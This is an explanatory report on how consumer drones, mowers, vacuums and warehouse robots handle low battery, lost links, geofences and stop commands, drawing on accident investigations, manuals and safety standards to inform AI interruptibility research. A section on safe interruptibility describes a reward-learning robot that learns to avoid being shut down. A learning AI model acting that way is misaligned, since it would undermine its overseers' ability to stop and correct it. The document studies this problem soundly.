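# What fail-safe and return-home behavior in consumer robots and drones shows about interruptibility

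## Interrupting a robot in the middle of a task

A machine is interruptible if people can pause, redirect or stop it at any point. AI safety researchers care about this because a capable software agent may have reasons to keep going when its operators want it to stop. Robots on sale today present a simpler form of the problem. Drones, robotic mowers, robot vacuums and warehouse robots run low on power, lose radio contact, reach boundaries or are stopped by someone pressing a button, often with a job half done, and their makers have to decide beforehand what the robot will do next.

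An interruption is any event meant to make one of these machines pause, change or abandon its task. It may come from a person or from a condition the machine monitors, such as battery level. The machine's response is its fallback action. A drone may hover, fly home or land, a vacuum may drive to its dock, and either may cut power.

Interrupting a robot for safety can conflict with its task, as happened near Willington in County Durham on 1 December 2025. A DJI M30T drone was searching for a missing person at night when its battery ran low and it began an automatic return-to-home (RTH), a fallback in which a drone flies to a stored position, the home point, and lands. The pilot cancelled the return and flew on manually, and the drone later hit a power line that the pilot had not seen, according to the United Kingdom's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026). The AAIB names neither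 the operator nor the reason for the cancellation. Returning home protects the drone and anyone beneath it, but it sets back the search for the missing person. *Force drone operators deployed 543 times in last six months* (Durham Police, 2025) counts 27 missing people whom the force's drones had helped to find since January 2025.

### Four sources of interruption

The battery caused the interruption at Willington, but a lost radio link, a software boundary or the pilot could also have caused one. These causes pose rather different problems, and PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, lists separate settings for each.

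A low battery is the one interruption whose cause nobody can remove in flight. A pilot can cancel the return, but the battery keeps draining. AAIB (2024) describes a pilot in Derby who began a high-priority search on 31 January 2024 with 15 minutes of battery left. The return alarm came on about 12 minutes after take-off, and he cancelled it because he believed he could still finish. Shortly afterwards the drone started to land where it was, close to obstacles, and it struck some small trees as he tried to steer it clear. Cancelling the return had led to a more severe interruption, an automatic landing, with less energy left to deal with it.

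A lost link is the loss of the radio connection between a machine and its operator. The machine can detect this only when a regular signal (a heartbeat) stops arriving, so the designer has to decide how long the machine should wait before treating the link as lost. Until PX4's timeout for a lost controller runs out, the drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received, so the manual recommends a short timeout. The drone then holds its position for a second delay while it waits for the controller to reconnect. The manual suggests making this delay longer on long-range flights, so that a brief dropout does not send the drone home. A lost link also removes the person who would normally correct a bad fallback action.

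A geofence is a software boundary that a machine should not cross. It can be no more accurate than the machine's knowledge of its own position, and it may also act late. PX4's standard geofence, for example, acts only after the drone has crossed the line. For a boundary that a drone must never cross, the manual tells operators to set up a second geofence inside it.

Human commands range from a pause request to a kill switch, which stops the motors directly instead of letting the machine end its task in an orderly way. These commands depend on a working link and on a person who notices the problem in time and picks the right control.

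When several interruptions happen at once, PX4 takes the most severe of the actions they trigger. For example, if losing one connection triggers a return and losing another triggers a landing, the drone lands.

### Four questions every design must answer

Whatever the source of an interruption, a designer has to decide what triggers it, what fallback action the machine takes, who can override that action, and whether the task resumes afterwards. An override is a command that cancels or replaces what the machine is doing, including a fallback action.

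A return-home trigger set at a fixed battery percentage doesn't account for how far away the drone is. PX4 therefore offers another rule, which compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to get back and turns a distant drone round earlier. Without an estimate of remaining flight time, this rule never triggers and gives no warning, which leaves the drone with only the fixed percentage.

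A sensible fallback action depends on what still works. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), a design study for drones over cities, ranks fallback actions by the severity of the failure. If an outside service is temporarily unavailable, the drone hovers. If communication is permanently lost, or something on board has failed but the drone can still navigate, it returns to base. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing. If it can do none of this safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. Each successive action requires less of the drone to be working, but abandons more of the task and usually carries a greater risk of damage to the drone.

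The main issue at Willington was who may override the automatic action. PX4's default for most interruptions is to hold position for a set number of seconds before doing anything else, which gives the user time to notice and step in. The user can override by switching to another flight mode but not by moving the sticks during the hold, presumably because a startled pilot might move them by accident. A flight at Kettering on 16 October 2025 is evidence against giving pilots less power to cancel a return, which Willington and Derby might seem to support. A pilot was bringing a drone back at low level when its low battery set off the automatic return. The drone climbed and, according to the AAIB, struck overhead power lines before the pilot had cancelled the procedure. A handful of accidents cannot settle which rule is safer overall, but they show that either the automatic action or the human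 override can be the mistake.

Resuming a task gets less attention than stopping it. Once PX4's distance-based rule has started a return, the drone keeps going home even if its battery estimate improves on the way. By contrast, *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) describes a safety layer for air taxis that halts the aircraft when an obstacle threatens and hands control back to the mission software once the obstacle has moved away. The difference is reasonable, since a battery does not recharge in flight. For software agents, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends safe resumption procedures alongside any means of interruption, so that work can continue if overseers find the interruption was unwarranted. This affects safety as well as convenience, because people will hesitate to press a stop button if they would lose a day's work.

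### Stopping and reaching a safe state

When a robot vacuum cuts its motors, it comes to rest on the floor and can usually stay there indefinitely. Stopping it is therefore nearly the same as bringing it to a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain without endangering anyone. The two are very different for a drone, which falls if it cuts its motors in flight.

AAIB's *Aeryon SkyRanger R60* (2021) describes a drone crash caused by a stop command that worked. In June 2020 a police pilot was searching for a missing person around a pond in Crawley at night when his controller showed an icon he did not recognise. He tried to clear it with the stylus. The icon belonged to the emergency cut-out, which stops all four motors after three taps within three seconds, and the drone dropped about 70 feet into the pond. AAIB notes that, by an oil-industry method for assessing dropped objects,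 an object of the drone's maximum take-off weight, 3.5 kg, can kill a person wearing a hard hat if it falls only 4 metres.

Two flights in October 2024, both recorded in AAIB (2025), show less obvious versions of the same gap. Near Lode in Cambridgeshire, a drone began its low-voltage emergency landing routine just as its pilot landed it. The routine starts with a climb to 15 metres. When the pilot saw the drone rising without his command, he cut all power, and it fell from about 6 metres. Each safety measure was reasonable by itself, but together they caused the crash. Thirteen days later, another pilot paused a survey flight about a metre above the Thames to avoid a pier, and the drone lost height and dropped into the water for reasons nobody established. A paused drone has to hover, which requires its motors and sensors to keep working accurately, and a fault in any of them can make it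 fall.

Even when hovering works, it is safe only for a while. In the air-taxi design, an aircraft that has stopped for an obstacle still has to land eventually, and if the obstacle stays in its path, a person has to step in, perhaps remotely. Landing immediately requires a suitable site. *Drones that Think on their Feet*, a 2025 study of sudden landings, used a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) to choose one. The drone landed in all 20 runs, but not always safely. Fifteen runs ended on open rooftops that the researchers judged safe, two on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment, and two on highways, one of which already had a vehicle on it. In the remaining run, the model mistook pipes for birds and rejected a clear roof to protect them, and the program forced a landing when it reached its limit of ten rounds.

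Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it is designed to enter a less dangerous condition after a fault or a lost input. A machine can have either this property or interruptibility without the other. The SkyRanger at Crawley could be interrupted, and it fell as a result. In March 2024, at East Garston in Berkshire, a drone returning to its landing site entered a low-battery mode, stopped responding to the controller and then clipped a hedge. A low-battery mode is meant to land the aircraft before its power runs out, which is a fail-safe purpose, but for those moments the pilot could not redirect the drone.

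The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The requirement will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Article 14 does not define a safe state. For a drone, it depends on height, remaining energy and what lies below. A software agent halfway through moving a company's files may have no obvious safe state.

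### Machines with no stake in finishing

Most of these robots follow fixed rules. When the battery reaches a set level, PX4 carries out the action that the user chose in a menu, without weighing the value of finishing the search. At Derby, the pilot wanted to finish and cancelled the return, while the machine had no incentive either way.

A robot that learns from rewards might learn to avoid being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard example of a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. This gives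 the robot a reason to stay inside and sort, though nobody meant to teach it that. An agent is safely interruptible if being interrupted does not teach it to seek or avoid interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility is narrower than the term suggests. Like drone designers, they separate the trigger of an interruption from the behaviour it imposes, and their definition has to hold whatever that behaviour is. An agent could fully meet it even if the interruption cut a drone's motors at 70 feet. A drone with fixed rules meets it trivially because it learns nothing from being interrupted. Years of drones returning home on command are therefore good evidence about triggers, fallback actions and overrides, but very weak evidence about whether an agent that stood to lose something by being interrupted would also comply.

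The evidence on robots also varies in kind. Manuals and other design documents show what a maker intended, including thresholds and delays, but not whether the product behaves that way. Controlled tests can check the behaviour, but only under the conditions the testers chose. Accident investigations can trace one failure to its cause, as when the SkyRanger's manufacturer confirmed the three taps from the flight data. Incident records cover many more events in much less depth. AAIB warns that its short entries are based wholly or largely on what the person in command reported, and that it cannot assure their accuracy. The records also leave out drones that fly home without trouble, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Theoretical work can directly address agents that learn and have something to gain, but its results depend on its assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong, for instance,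 assume that the operator has already designed a correct reward function for the task.

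## Design documents: how drones rank the mission, the battery, the radio link and the pilot

Manufacturers decide in advance what a drone should do if its battery runs low or its radio link fails during a mission, and they publish much of that logic in their manuals. DJI of China and Skydio of the United States describe finished products in which most of these decisions are already made. ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source autopilots that companies and hobbyists build into their own aircraft, so their documentation mostly lists choices the builder still has to make. The four differ in many details but rank the mission, the battery, the radio link and the pilot in much the same way. An operator can often let an automatic mission continue without a radio link. Continuing on a low battery is harder, and DJI and Skydio drones usually don't allow it once there is only enough charge left to land.

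### Low battery: a return, then a landing

DJI (2025) describes how the Matrice 400, a large industrial drone, responds to a low battery in two stages. When the remaining charge is only just enough to reach the home point, the controller shows a prompt with a countdown. If the pilot confirms or lets the countdown run out, the drone flies home. If the pilot cancels and flies on, the drone starts to land by itself once it has only enough charge to descend from its current height. The pilot cannot cancel this landing but can still steer the drone horizontally and change its descent speed.

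A pilot can apparently delay the automatic landing until there is no power left to land with. DJI warns pilots not to keep pushing the throttle stick up during the landing, because the drone will crash when the battery runs out. That warning would be pointless if the throttle could not hold the drone up. DJI uses the same scheme on the Mini 2, a small, less expensive consumer drone, where the pilot can cancel the return and steer the final landing but not call it off.

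Skydio's older drones give the pilot more say at the first stage. The X2's default low-battery setting is "Always Ask", according to Skydio. The drone warns the pilot when it has just enough charge to get back, and the pilot chooses what to do. When two minutes of flight time remain, a countdown starts, after which the drone begins a landing that the pilot can nudge but not cancel. With the same setting, the Skydio 2 returns home only if the pilot commands it, according to a separate Skydio guide.

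If the pilot doesn't respond, a DJI drone returns home, while a Skydio drone set to "Always Ask" stays out. DJI's default seems safer, since a pilot who doesn't respond may be busy or looking away from the screen, and can cancel a return later but cannot recover the battery charge used while waiting. However, the accident at Kettering, where the automatic return took a drone up into power lines, is a reason to ask first. Skydio has since moved towards DJI's approach. It says the newer X10 returns after a countdown unless the pilot cancels, although Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* still lists a setting for asking before a low-battery return.

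Skydio's documents conflict on whether a pilot can cancel the X10's second stage, the critical-battery landing. The general help article says the pilot cannot cancel it once it has begun. Skydio's *Drone as First Responder RPIC Reference Card*, a summary for pilots who fly drones to emergencies, says the pilot can cancel it, but at a greatly increased risk of collision. The documents might describe different software versions, or the card might include the countdown before the landing as part of the landing. Either way, a pilot who had read only one of them could be wrong about an important override.

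ArduPilot lets the user choose a separate action for a second, lower battery threshold. In its *Battery Failsafe* documentation, which covers multicopters, the first threshold trips when the voltage stays below a set level (10.5 volts by default) for more than ten seconds, or when the estimated remaining capacity falls below a set level (20% of a full battery is suggested). The documentation suggests returning home at the first threshold and landing at the second.

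This second threshold matters most when the pilot overrides the action triggered by the first. An ArduPilot pilot can take back control at any time by changing flight mode, and the battery failsafe will not interrupt the flight again unless someone has set up the second threshold. On fixed-wing aircraft, the second threshold is off by default, as is the voltage trigger at the first, according to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*. A pilot who overrides the autopilot may then be the only one monitoring the battery, perhaps without realising it.

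PX4's recommended setting also has the drone return at one battery level and land at a lower one, and adds the distance-based rule that makes a distant drone turn back earlier. For aircraft with a parachute, PX4 offers a variant that shuts down the motors at the lower level instead of landing, so that the aircraft can come down slowly without power. By default, PX4 prevents the motors from starting if the battery is below the level that would trigger a return.

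### Why a fixed battery percentage fails

Suppose a drone is 1,500 metres from home and flies at 10 m/s through the air. In still air it gets back in 150 seconds. Against a 5 m/s headwind it covers only 5 metres of ground each second, so the trip takes 300 seconds. Against a 10 m/s headwind it makes no progress and never arrives, however large its battery. For distance *d*, airspeed *v* and headwind *w*, the return time is

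*t* = *d* / (*v* − *w*),

as long as *v* is greater than *w*.

To turn these times into battery percentages, suppose a full battery lasts 30 minutes and drains at a steady rate. Each percentage point then equals 18 seconds of flight.

| Headwind | Speed over the ground | Time to get home | Share of a full battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 10 m/s | 150 s | 8% |
| 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 300 s | 17% |
| 6 m/s | 4 m/s | 375 s | 21% |
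| 8 m/s | 2 m/s | 750 s | 42% |
| 10 m/s | 0 m/s | never | no amount is enough |

A return trigger fixed at 20% leaves 360 seconds of flight, which is ample in still air. Against a 5 m/s headwind, it leaves a minute for climbing, landing and any error in the estimate. Against 6 m/s, the battery runs out about 60 metres short of home, and against 8 m/s, it runs out before the drone gets halfway. If the drone were only 200 metres away in still air, the same trigger would end its task with more than five minutes of flight to spare. Raising the trigger to 30% only moves the point of failure from a headwind of just under 6 m/s to one of just over 7 m/s, and it ends flights close to home even earlier.

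With the same 5 m/s wind behind it on the way out, the drone would have covered the 1,500 metres in 100 seconds, a third of the time it needs to get back. A pilot who assumes the return will take about as long as the outward flight will turn round too late.

An adaptive threshold replaces the percentage with a comparison of two times. The drone should turn back when

time left in the battery ≤ *k* × time to get home + *m*,

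where *k* is a constant safety factor, which allows more spare time on longer trips, and *m* is a fixed reserve. With a *k* of 1.1 and an *m* of 60 seconds, the drone in the example would turn back at about 13% in still air and 22% against a 5 m/s wind. PX4's distance-based rule has a factor and a margin of this kind.

Both sides of the comparison are estimates. PX4 can calculate the time left from the battery's state of charge, its capacity and the average current, so an error in any of these changes when the drone turns back. The capacity setting is blank by default, and for many batteries the rule cannot work until someone fills it in. Voltage is hard to interpret because it drops under heavy load, and ArduPilot lets users choose between the raw reading and a corrected one.

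The time to get home depends on the whole route, including the climb at the start and the descent at the end. Wingtra's *Failsafe scenarios*, which covers a survey drone that takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane, lists distance, wind speed and wind direction among the factors. It also lists the take-off site's height above sea level, the height at which the drone changes from hovering to forward flight, and the mission design.

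Wind is probably the hardest of these to estimate, because small errors matter most when the headwind is nearly as fast as the drone. In the example, going from no wind to 1 m/s adds about 17 seconds to the return, while going from 8 to 9 m/s adds 750. The wind may also be different on the way home. The Matrice 400 has a default return altitude of 100 metres, and DJI warns that the drone cannot accurately calculate the battery it needs if its return altitude is far from its current altitude, because wind speed changes with height. In the example, a drone that climbed from a 5 m/s headwind into one of 8 m/s would need 42% of its battery to get home instead of 17%.

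Flying faster is only a partial remedy. The pilot of a Matrice can speed up the return with the stick, but this drains the battery faster, and if the drone flies too fast for the range of its sensors, it can no longer avoid obstacles. Wingtra treats strong wind as a separate reason to interrupt the flight and sends the drone home when the wind exceeds 12 m/s for 30 seconds. PX4 has a similar setting, off by default. One of its return modes also considers prearranged alternative landing sites (rally points), which may be quicker to reach than home. A drone already in a headwind as fast as its own airspeed cannot get home, whatever its battery threshold. It has to land nearby or fly somewhere downwind.

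### Lost link: wait, return or carry on

Drones differ in how long they wait for a lost link to come back. The Mini 2 starts its return after 11 seconds without a signal. Skydio's X10 waits 10 seconds by default, and operators can extend this to three minutes. It then returns, hovers over the landing place for 30 seconds and lands.

How long a drone should wait after losing its radio link depends on what it is doing. Wingtra's drone waits 60 seconds by default, but only 3 if the operator has been steering it through the app in a hover, presumably because a hand-flown drone has lost its only source of instructions, while one on a planned route still has a plan to follow. A drone can also continue its task during the wait. If a Skydio 2 is filming a moving subject when the link fails, it keeps following the subject for 30 seconds before heading home.

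The pilot's own equipment can cause a lost link. The X10's controller shuts down if it reaches 50 °C, and the drone then does whatever its owner chose for a lost connection. The US Department of the Interior (2026) warned that a powerful handheld radio within about 12 inches of the same controller can break the connection and trigger an automatic return. Emergency crews often carry such radios, so this fault could interrupt searches, where returning home does the most harm. A second link helps because an X10 with both a direct radio link and a 5G connection switches to whichever still works. If both fail, it hovers for up to three minutes and then returns or lands.

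A link can also fail in one direction, so that the drone still receives signals from the ground station but the ground station receives none from the drone. Checking for a heartbeat from the ground would not reveal this, because the heartbeat still arrives. ArduPilot's fixed-wing software therefore has a stricter setting that also treats the link as lost when the drone's radio reports that the ground station is receiving nothing.

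A drone returning home after losing its radio link often regains the link on the way, and its software must then either resume the task or continue the return. ArduPilot's fixed-wing software handles a lost link in two stages, short and long. By default, the aircraft circles during the short stage and resumes what it was doing if the signal comes back. If the outage lasts long enough to trigger the return, the aircraft keeps returning even after the signal recovers, until the pilot selects another mode. The Matrice 400 also continues its return after the signal recovers, and the pilot can then cancel it. Continuing the return avoids a loop in which a drone at the edge of radio range turns for home, regains its link, resumes the mission and loses the link again.

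Hovering is the other common choice, but the drone must still return or land when its battery runs low. An X2 with automatic return switched off hovers until its battery is low and then lands where it is. The X10 tries to return at low battery, but descends straight down if poor light has degraded its visual navigation.

A drone flying a planned survey, though, may not need to stop when it loses its radio link. ArduPilot has settings that let an aircraft continue an automatic mission after losing contact with the pilot's controller or the ground station, and PX4 lets users choose flight modes in which it ignores either loss. PX4 also has an option for operators who fly several drones from one station. If a drone loses contact with the pilot's controller, this option makes it hover without raising an alarm if it is being flown by hand, and ignores the loss if it is flying automatically. DJI's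 *Control Authority* (2017), a guide for developers who put their own computer on board a DJI drone, describes a setting that lets the onboard program continue its mission instead of the drone returning home by default.

These settings rank the mission above the radio link but not above the battery. On ArduPilot multicopters, the options for continuing a mission without a link don't change the response to a low battery. The only option in the same group that does lets an aircraft that is already landing finish its landing. Users can switch off the battery response separately, so the autopilot's developers recommend this ranking but don't enforce it.

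### When several commands conflict

Low batteries and lost links tend to occur together, because a drone at the end of a long outward flight is both short of charge and far from its pilot. When several failsafes trigger at once, PX4 takes the most severe action. In order of increasing severity, the actions are a warning, hovering, returning, landing, stopping the motors, and flight termination, which shuts down the flight controls and can open a parachute.

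The rule is predictable, so an operator can work out the result of any combination of failures beforehand. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* lets users try combinations in a web browser, running the same code as the aircraft. But the scale ranks actions by how drastic they are, which may have little to do with how well they suit the situation. For example, an operator who usually flies over empty fields might choose landing as the response to a lost ground station and return as the response to a lost controller. If both fail over a town, the drone will land in the town even though it could have flown home.

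Some actions also become impossible when the drone loses track of its position. In automatic flight, or if the pilot's controller has failed too, PX4 first tries to return, which requires a valid global position and a stored home point. If it can't return, it lands, which requires only a rough local estimate of its movement. If it lacks that estimate too, it descends and may drift. If a pilot is flying by hand when the position estimate fails, PX4 leaves the pilot in control. It switches to a mode that holds height but not position or, if the height estimate has also failed, to one that only keeps the aircraft stable.

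PX4 makes the drone hover before it acts, which leaves time for a person to intervene or a fault to clear. If a satellite-positioning fault clears during the hover, the drone skips the planned return or landing and resumes its mission. If the fault clears after the return has begun, the return continues. PX4 ignores stick movements during its hover, but the Matrice 400 responds to them during a return, which helps in an emergency because a pilot can find a stick faster than a mode switch. Pulling the pitch stick fully back or pressing the pause button makes the Matrice 400 brake, hover and abandon the return.

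A drone may also take commands from more than one source. DJI's developer guide ranks the pilot's remote controller above a phone app, and both above an onboard computer. The pilot can retake control at any time with a switch. On some of the models covered, however, the switch gives the pilot control only temporarily, and DJI tells developers to make their programs detect the switch and stop sending commands. The ranking on those drones therefore depends on the developer's program. A program without that check could take control back from the pilot even if the drone had no fault and nobody intended it. Since the guide dates from 2017, it is evidence of how such a design can go wrong, not of how DJI's current drones behave.

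Giving the pilot top priority creates a further problem if the autopilot treats other signals as the pilot's commands. ArduPilot's fixed-wing documentation warns of one such case. Some radio receivers respond to a lost signal by sending preset stick and switch positions, which the autopilot cannot distinguish from real commands under certain settings. If an aircraft with a low battery drops out of radio range during an automatic landing, the receiver sends its preset flight mode. The autopilot switches to that mode as if the pilot had selected it, the landing stops and the aircraft eventually crashes.

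### What the law requires on lost link

Neither the European Union nor the United States prescribes one fallback action for ordinary drones. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 sets product rules for drones sold under class labels. An untethered drone in classes C1 to C3 (up to 25 kg) must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. Hovering to reconnect and then returning or landing could meet that requirement. In the United States, Part 107, the main rule for small commercial drones, puts the duty on the pilot, who must check before flying that the control links work and make sure that the drone will not pose an undue hazard if the pilot loses control for any reason.

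Part 107 generally requires pilots to keep their drones in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a new rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, where a pilot who loses the radio link may have no other way to know what the drone is doing. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes performance-based regulations, which set required results and leave much of the method to the operator. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, operators would have to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for handling lost links, and get FAA approval for the areas where they fly.

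None of this is in force yet. Congress gave the FAA 16 months after the proposal was published in August 2025 to issue a final rule. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the deadline of 7 December 2026 had passed without one. On 8 December the rule was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. For now, what a drone does after losing its link depends mostly on its maker's defaults and whether its owner has changed them.

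### Less energy, less say for the pilot

On DJI and Skydio drones, the pilot has less power to override the drone as the battery drains. When the battery is well charged, the pilot can cancel a return for any reason. When there is just enough charge to get home, the pilot can still refuse to return, but the manuals warn of the consequences. When there is only enough charge to land, the pilot can influence where the drone lands but generally can't stop it from landing. The drone is not fully interruptible at that stage, because a person can redirect it but can't pause it.

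A good argument for this is that the pilot mostly loses options that would disappear anyway when the battery ran out. Refusing to land might gain a minute of flight, but the drone would then fall instead of descending under power. The pilot at Derby believed he had time to finish his search, and pilots in the middle of an urgent task may often misjudge how long they have. Letting the pilot steer also keeps the most useful part of human control, since someone on the ground may see a fence or a bystander that the drone's sensors miss. DJI warns, for example, that the Matrice's downward cameras may not work properly over water, so the drone may fail to avoid landing in it.

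One argument against a low-battery landing that the pilot cannot cancel is that the battery estimate may be wrong, so the drone may start to land with plenty of energy left. Even if the estimate is correct, landing at once may not be the least bad choice. A drone descending beside a wall might need to climb for a few seconds to reach clear ground on the other side, and a pilot might reasonably risk running out of power to avoid landing on a busy road. Letting the pilot steer during the descent covers many of these cases but probably not all.

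Designers don't apply the pattern when the drone's sensors have failed. If an X10 loses both satellite positioning and visual navigation, it will not return or land automatically on a low battery. By default it begins an emergency landing after five seconds without stick input, but the pilot can stop that landing by moving a stick. (A pilot flying it from a browser-based control station cannot do this.) In its assisted flight mode, Wingtra's drone also does not return automatically on a low battery and only warns the operator. The pilot's authority thus increases when the drone has less information about its surroundings and decreases when it has good evidence that its battery is nearly empty.

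This is sensible as long as the drone can detect that its information is bad. If the battery gauge read too low without reporting a fault, the drone would still start a landing that the pilot could not cancel. A possible compromise is to let the pilot cancel even that landing, but only with a deliberate action such as holding down two buttons for three seconds, which Skydio already requires for cutting the motors in flight. Pilots could still make mistakes, since the pilot at Crawley deliberately tapped three times on an icon he had misunderstood.

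## Design documents: how mowers, vacuums and warehouse robots stop, dock and resume

A ground robot, unlike a drone, can stop almost anywhere, so its designers can worry less about the fallback action and more about what has to happen before it moves again. Safety standards specify much of this, and their basic rules come from factory machinery.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which are quoted in a manual from the motor maker JVL. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power, then removes the power once the machine is still. A category 2 stop brakes the same way but leaves the power on. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the company's robot arms stay on their planned path during a category 2 stop.

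A machine can take longer to stop if its power is cut at once than if its motors brake it. If a cart moving at 1.5 m/s loses power and friction slows it by 0.3 m/s every second, it rolls for 5 seconds and covers 3.75 metres. If its motors brake it five times as hard, it stops in 1 second and 75 centimetres. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of the help pages for its industrial equipment, warns people to stay out of a machine's working zone while it coasts down. Brakes that clamp shut when the power fails remove much of this problem. Without brakes, even a machine bolted to the floor can have parts that fall, as a drone does when it loses power. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, warns that gravity can pull down a vertical axis after someone has safely shut off its air supply.

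A category 2 stop leaves the machine ready to move, so wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for shutdown when there is danger. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Under this scheme, a hovering drone has made a category 2 stop, and one that lands and then switches off its motors has made something like a category 1 stop. The cut-out at 70 feet at Crawley was a category 0 stop.

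### An emergency stop has to stay stopped

Emergency stops have their own standard, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop always work and override every other function of the machine. The only limit is that the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

Once someone has pressed the button, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may work before then. Engineers call this latching. It protects a worker who has stopped a machine to clear a jam and has an arm inside it when a colleague sees it idle and presses start. The reset itself must not start the machine, so someone has to give a separate start command afterward.

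An earlier edition was stricter about where the reset happens. According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a person could reset the stop only where someone had triggered it. Whoever resets the machine is then close to whatever caused the stop and more likely to notice if the danger is still there.

Whether a machine follows these rules depends on how its builder sets it up. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes a ready-made software component for handling emergency stops. The builder can set it to restart automatically when someone releases the button, or to inhibit the restart. With automatic restart, releasing the button could set the machine moving unless another part of the control system holds it still.

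ISO 13850 also requires that people be able to press the emergency stop without first considering the consequences. Drones can't meet this requirement, as the accident at Crawley showed. The standard exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, which seems to include drones in flight. Designers of ground robots make stopping easy and restarting laborious, but drone designers have good reason to make the most complete stop the hardest command to give.

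Even for machines on the ground, ISO accepts the emergency stop only as a supplement to guards, sensors and other protections. Leuze explains that it ranks below measures that work even if no one notices the danger, because a person has to trigger it.

### Mowers: a button, a code and several sensors

A robotic mower carries spinning blades around a garden, often with nobody watching. Its product standard takes precedence over ISO 13850 where the two differ. SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition of an amendment to the European standard, requires a prominent stop button on top of the mower that overrides all other controls and stops all moving parts. A single push of no more than 30 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 3 kg weight, must be enough to work it.

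To restart the mower, a person must do one of three things: perform two separate actions, enter a code of at least four characters, or press several keys in response to prompts. The PIN that many owners think of as theft protection can therefore also serve as the latch, though a mower without a PIN can comply too. The clause on the stop button doesn't specify where the person restarting the mower has to be, which matters if the mower takes commands over the internet.

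Sensors cause most of the other interruptions. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), the international version of the mower standard, covers sensors for tilting, lifting, rolling over and hitting an obstruction. The European amendment requires the blades to stop within two seconds of a lift or tilt sensor triggering. The mower may then try to free itself, but only by driving in a different direction with the blades stopped.

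Experts have disagreed about how easily a mower's lift sensor should trigger. BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), the British edition of the standard before its amendments, notes that the UK committee voted against the standard and had concerns about the 60° angle at which the lift sensor operates. If the sensor reacts late, the blades could still be turning when someone has a hand under the edge, but a sensor that reacts too early would stop the mower on every bump in the lawn.

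For collisions, the standard limits both the impact and what follows. The mower may deliver at most 5 joules on impact, which is the energy of a 20 kg mower moving at about 0.7 m/s. It may push with up to 260 newtons for the first half second and 130 newtons after that. The wheels must stop driving towards the obstruction within

*t* = *D* / *v*,

where *D* is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point the blades can reach and *v* is its speed on approach. If *D* is 20 centimetres and the mower moves at 0.5 m/s, it has 0.4 seconds. A mower that kept its full speed for that long would just bring its blades to the point of contact, so one that brakes in time keeps them short of it. The mower must then move away in another direction. If the sensor is still pressed three seconds after the collision, the blades must stop too. These limits suit solid obstacles, and whether they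 protect a hedgehog is a question for tests.

### Losing the boundary

A mower also has to locate the edge of the lawn. Older designs use a buried wire that carries a signal, while many newer ones compare a satellite position with a stored map. The European standard allows either a boundary wire or a pre-programmed area, and with both the mower must not cross the boundary by more than its own length.

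If the mower stops receiving a signal it needs to recognise its working area, it may move no more than 1 metre and its blades must stop within 5 seconds. At 0.5 m/s it would travel 1 metre in 2 seconds, so it usually reaches the distance limit before the time limit. If the signal returns, the mower may resume by itself after completing a start-up procedure that indicates the blades are about to turn.

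This rule works better for mowers guided by a boundary wire than for those guided by satellite. A cut wire gives no signal, which the mower can easily detect. A satellite receiver beside a house may keep receiving signals that have bounced off the wall and calculate a position that is wrong by several metres, so the mower loses track of the boundary while it still has a signal.

The standard is stricter about stored boundaries than about boundary wires in one respect. If a stored working area changes, the mower needs a restart procedure before it can run automatically again. Presumably this is because anyone with access to the software could change a stored map remotely, without seeing the lawn as a person moving a wire would.

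Some electronic faults trigger the strictest response. If a fault makes the blades stop more slowly than normal, but within twice the permitted time, a person has to restart them by hand and gets only one attempt. If the blades take longer than that to stop, the mower may have to disable them until a qualified technician has repaired it.

### Vacuums: recharge and resume

Robot vacuums handle most interruptions without human help. When downward-facing cliff sensors detect a drop, such as at the top of stairs, the robot backs away. Owners can draw no-go zones on a map in the maker's app. When the battery runs low, the robot drives to its dock, and many models recharge and then clean the rest of the floor.

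A vacuum that recharges and resumes has to store a map, record where it has been and turn back while it can still reach the dock. A drone returning home also has to turn back in time, but with a vacuum very little is at stake. If it turns back too late, it stops short of the dock, perhaps under a sofa, and its owner has to fetch it.

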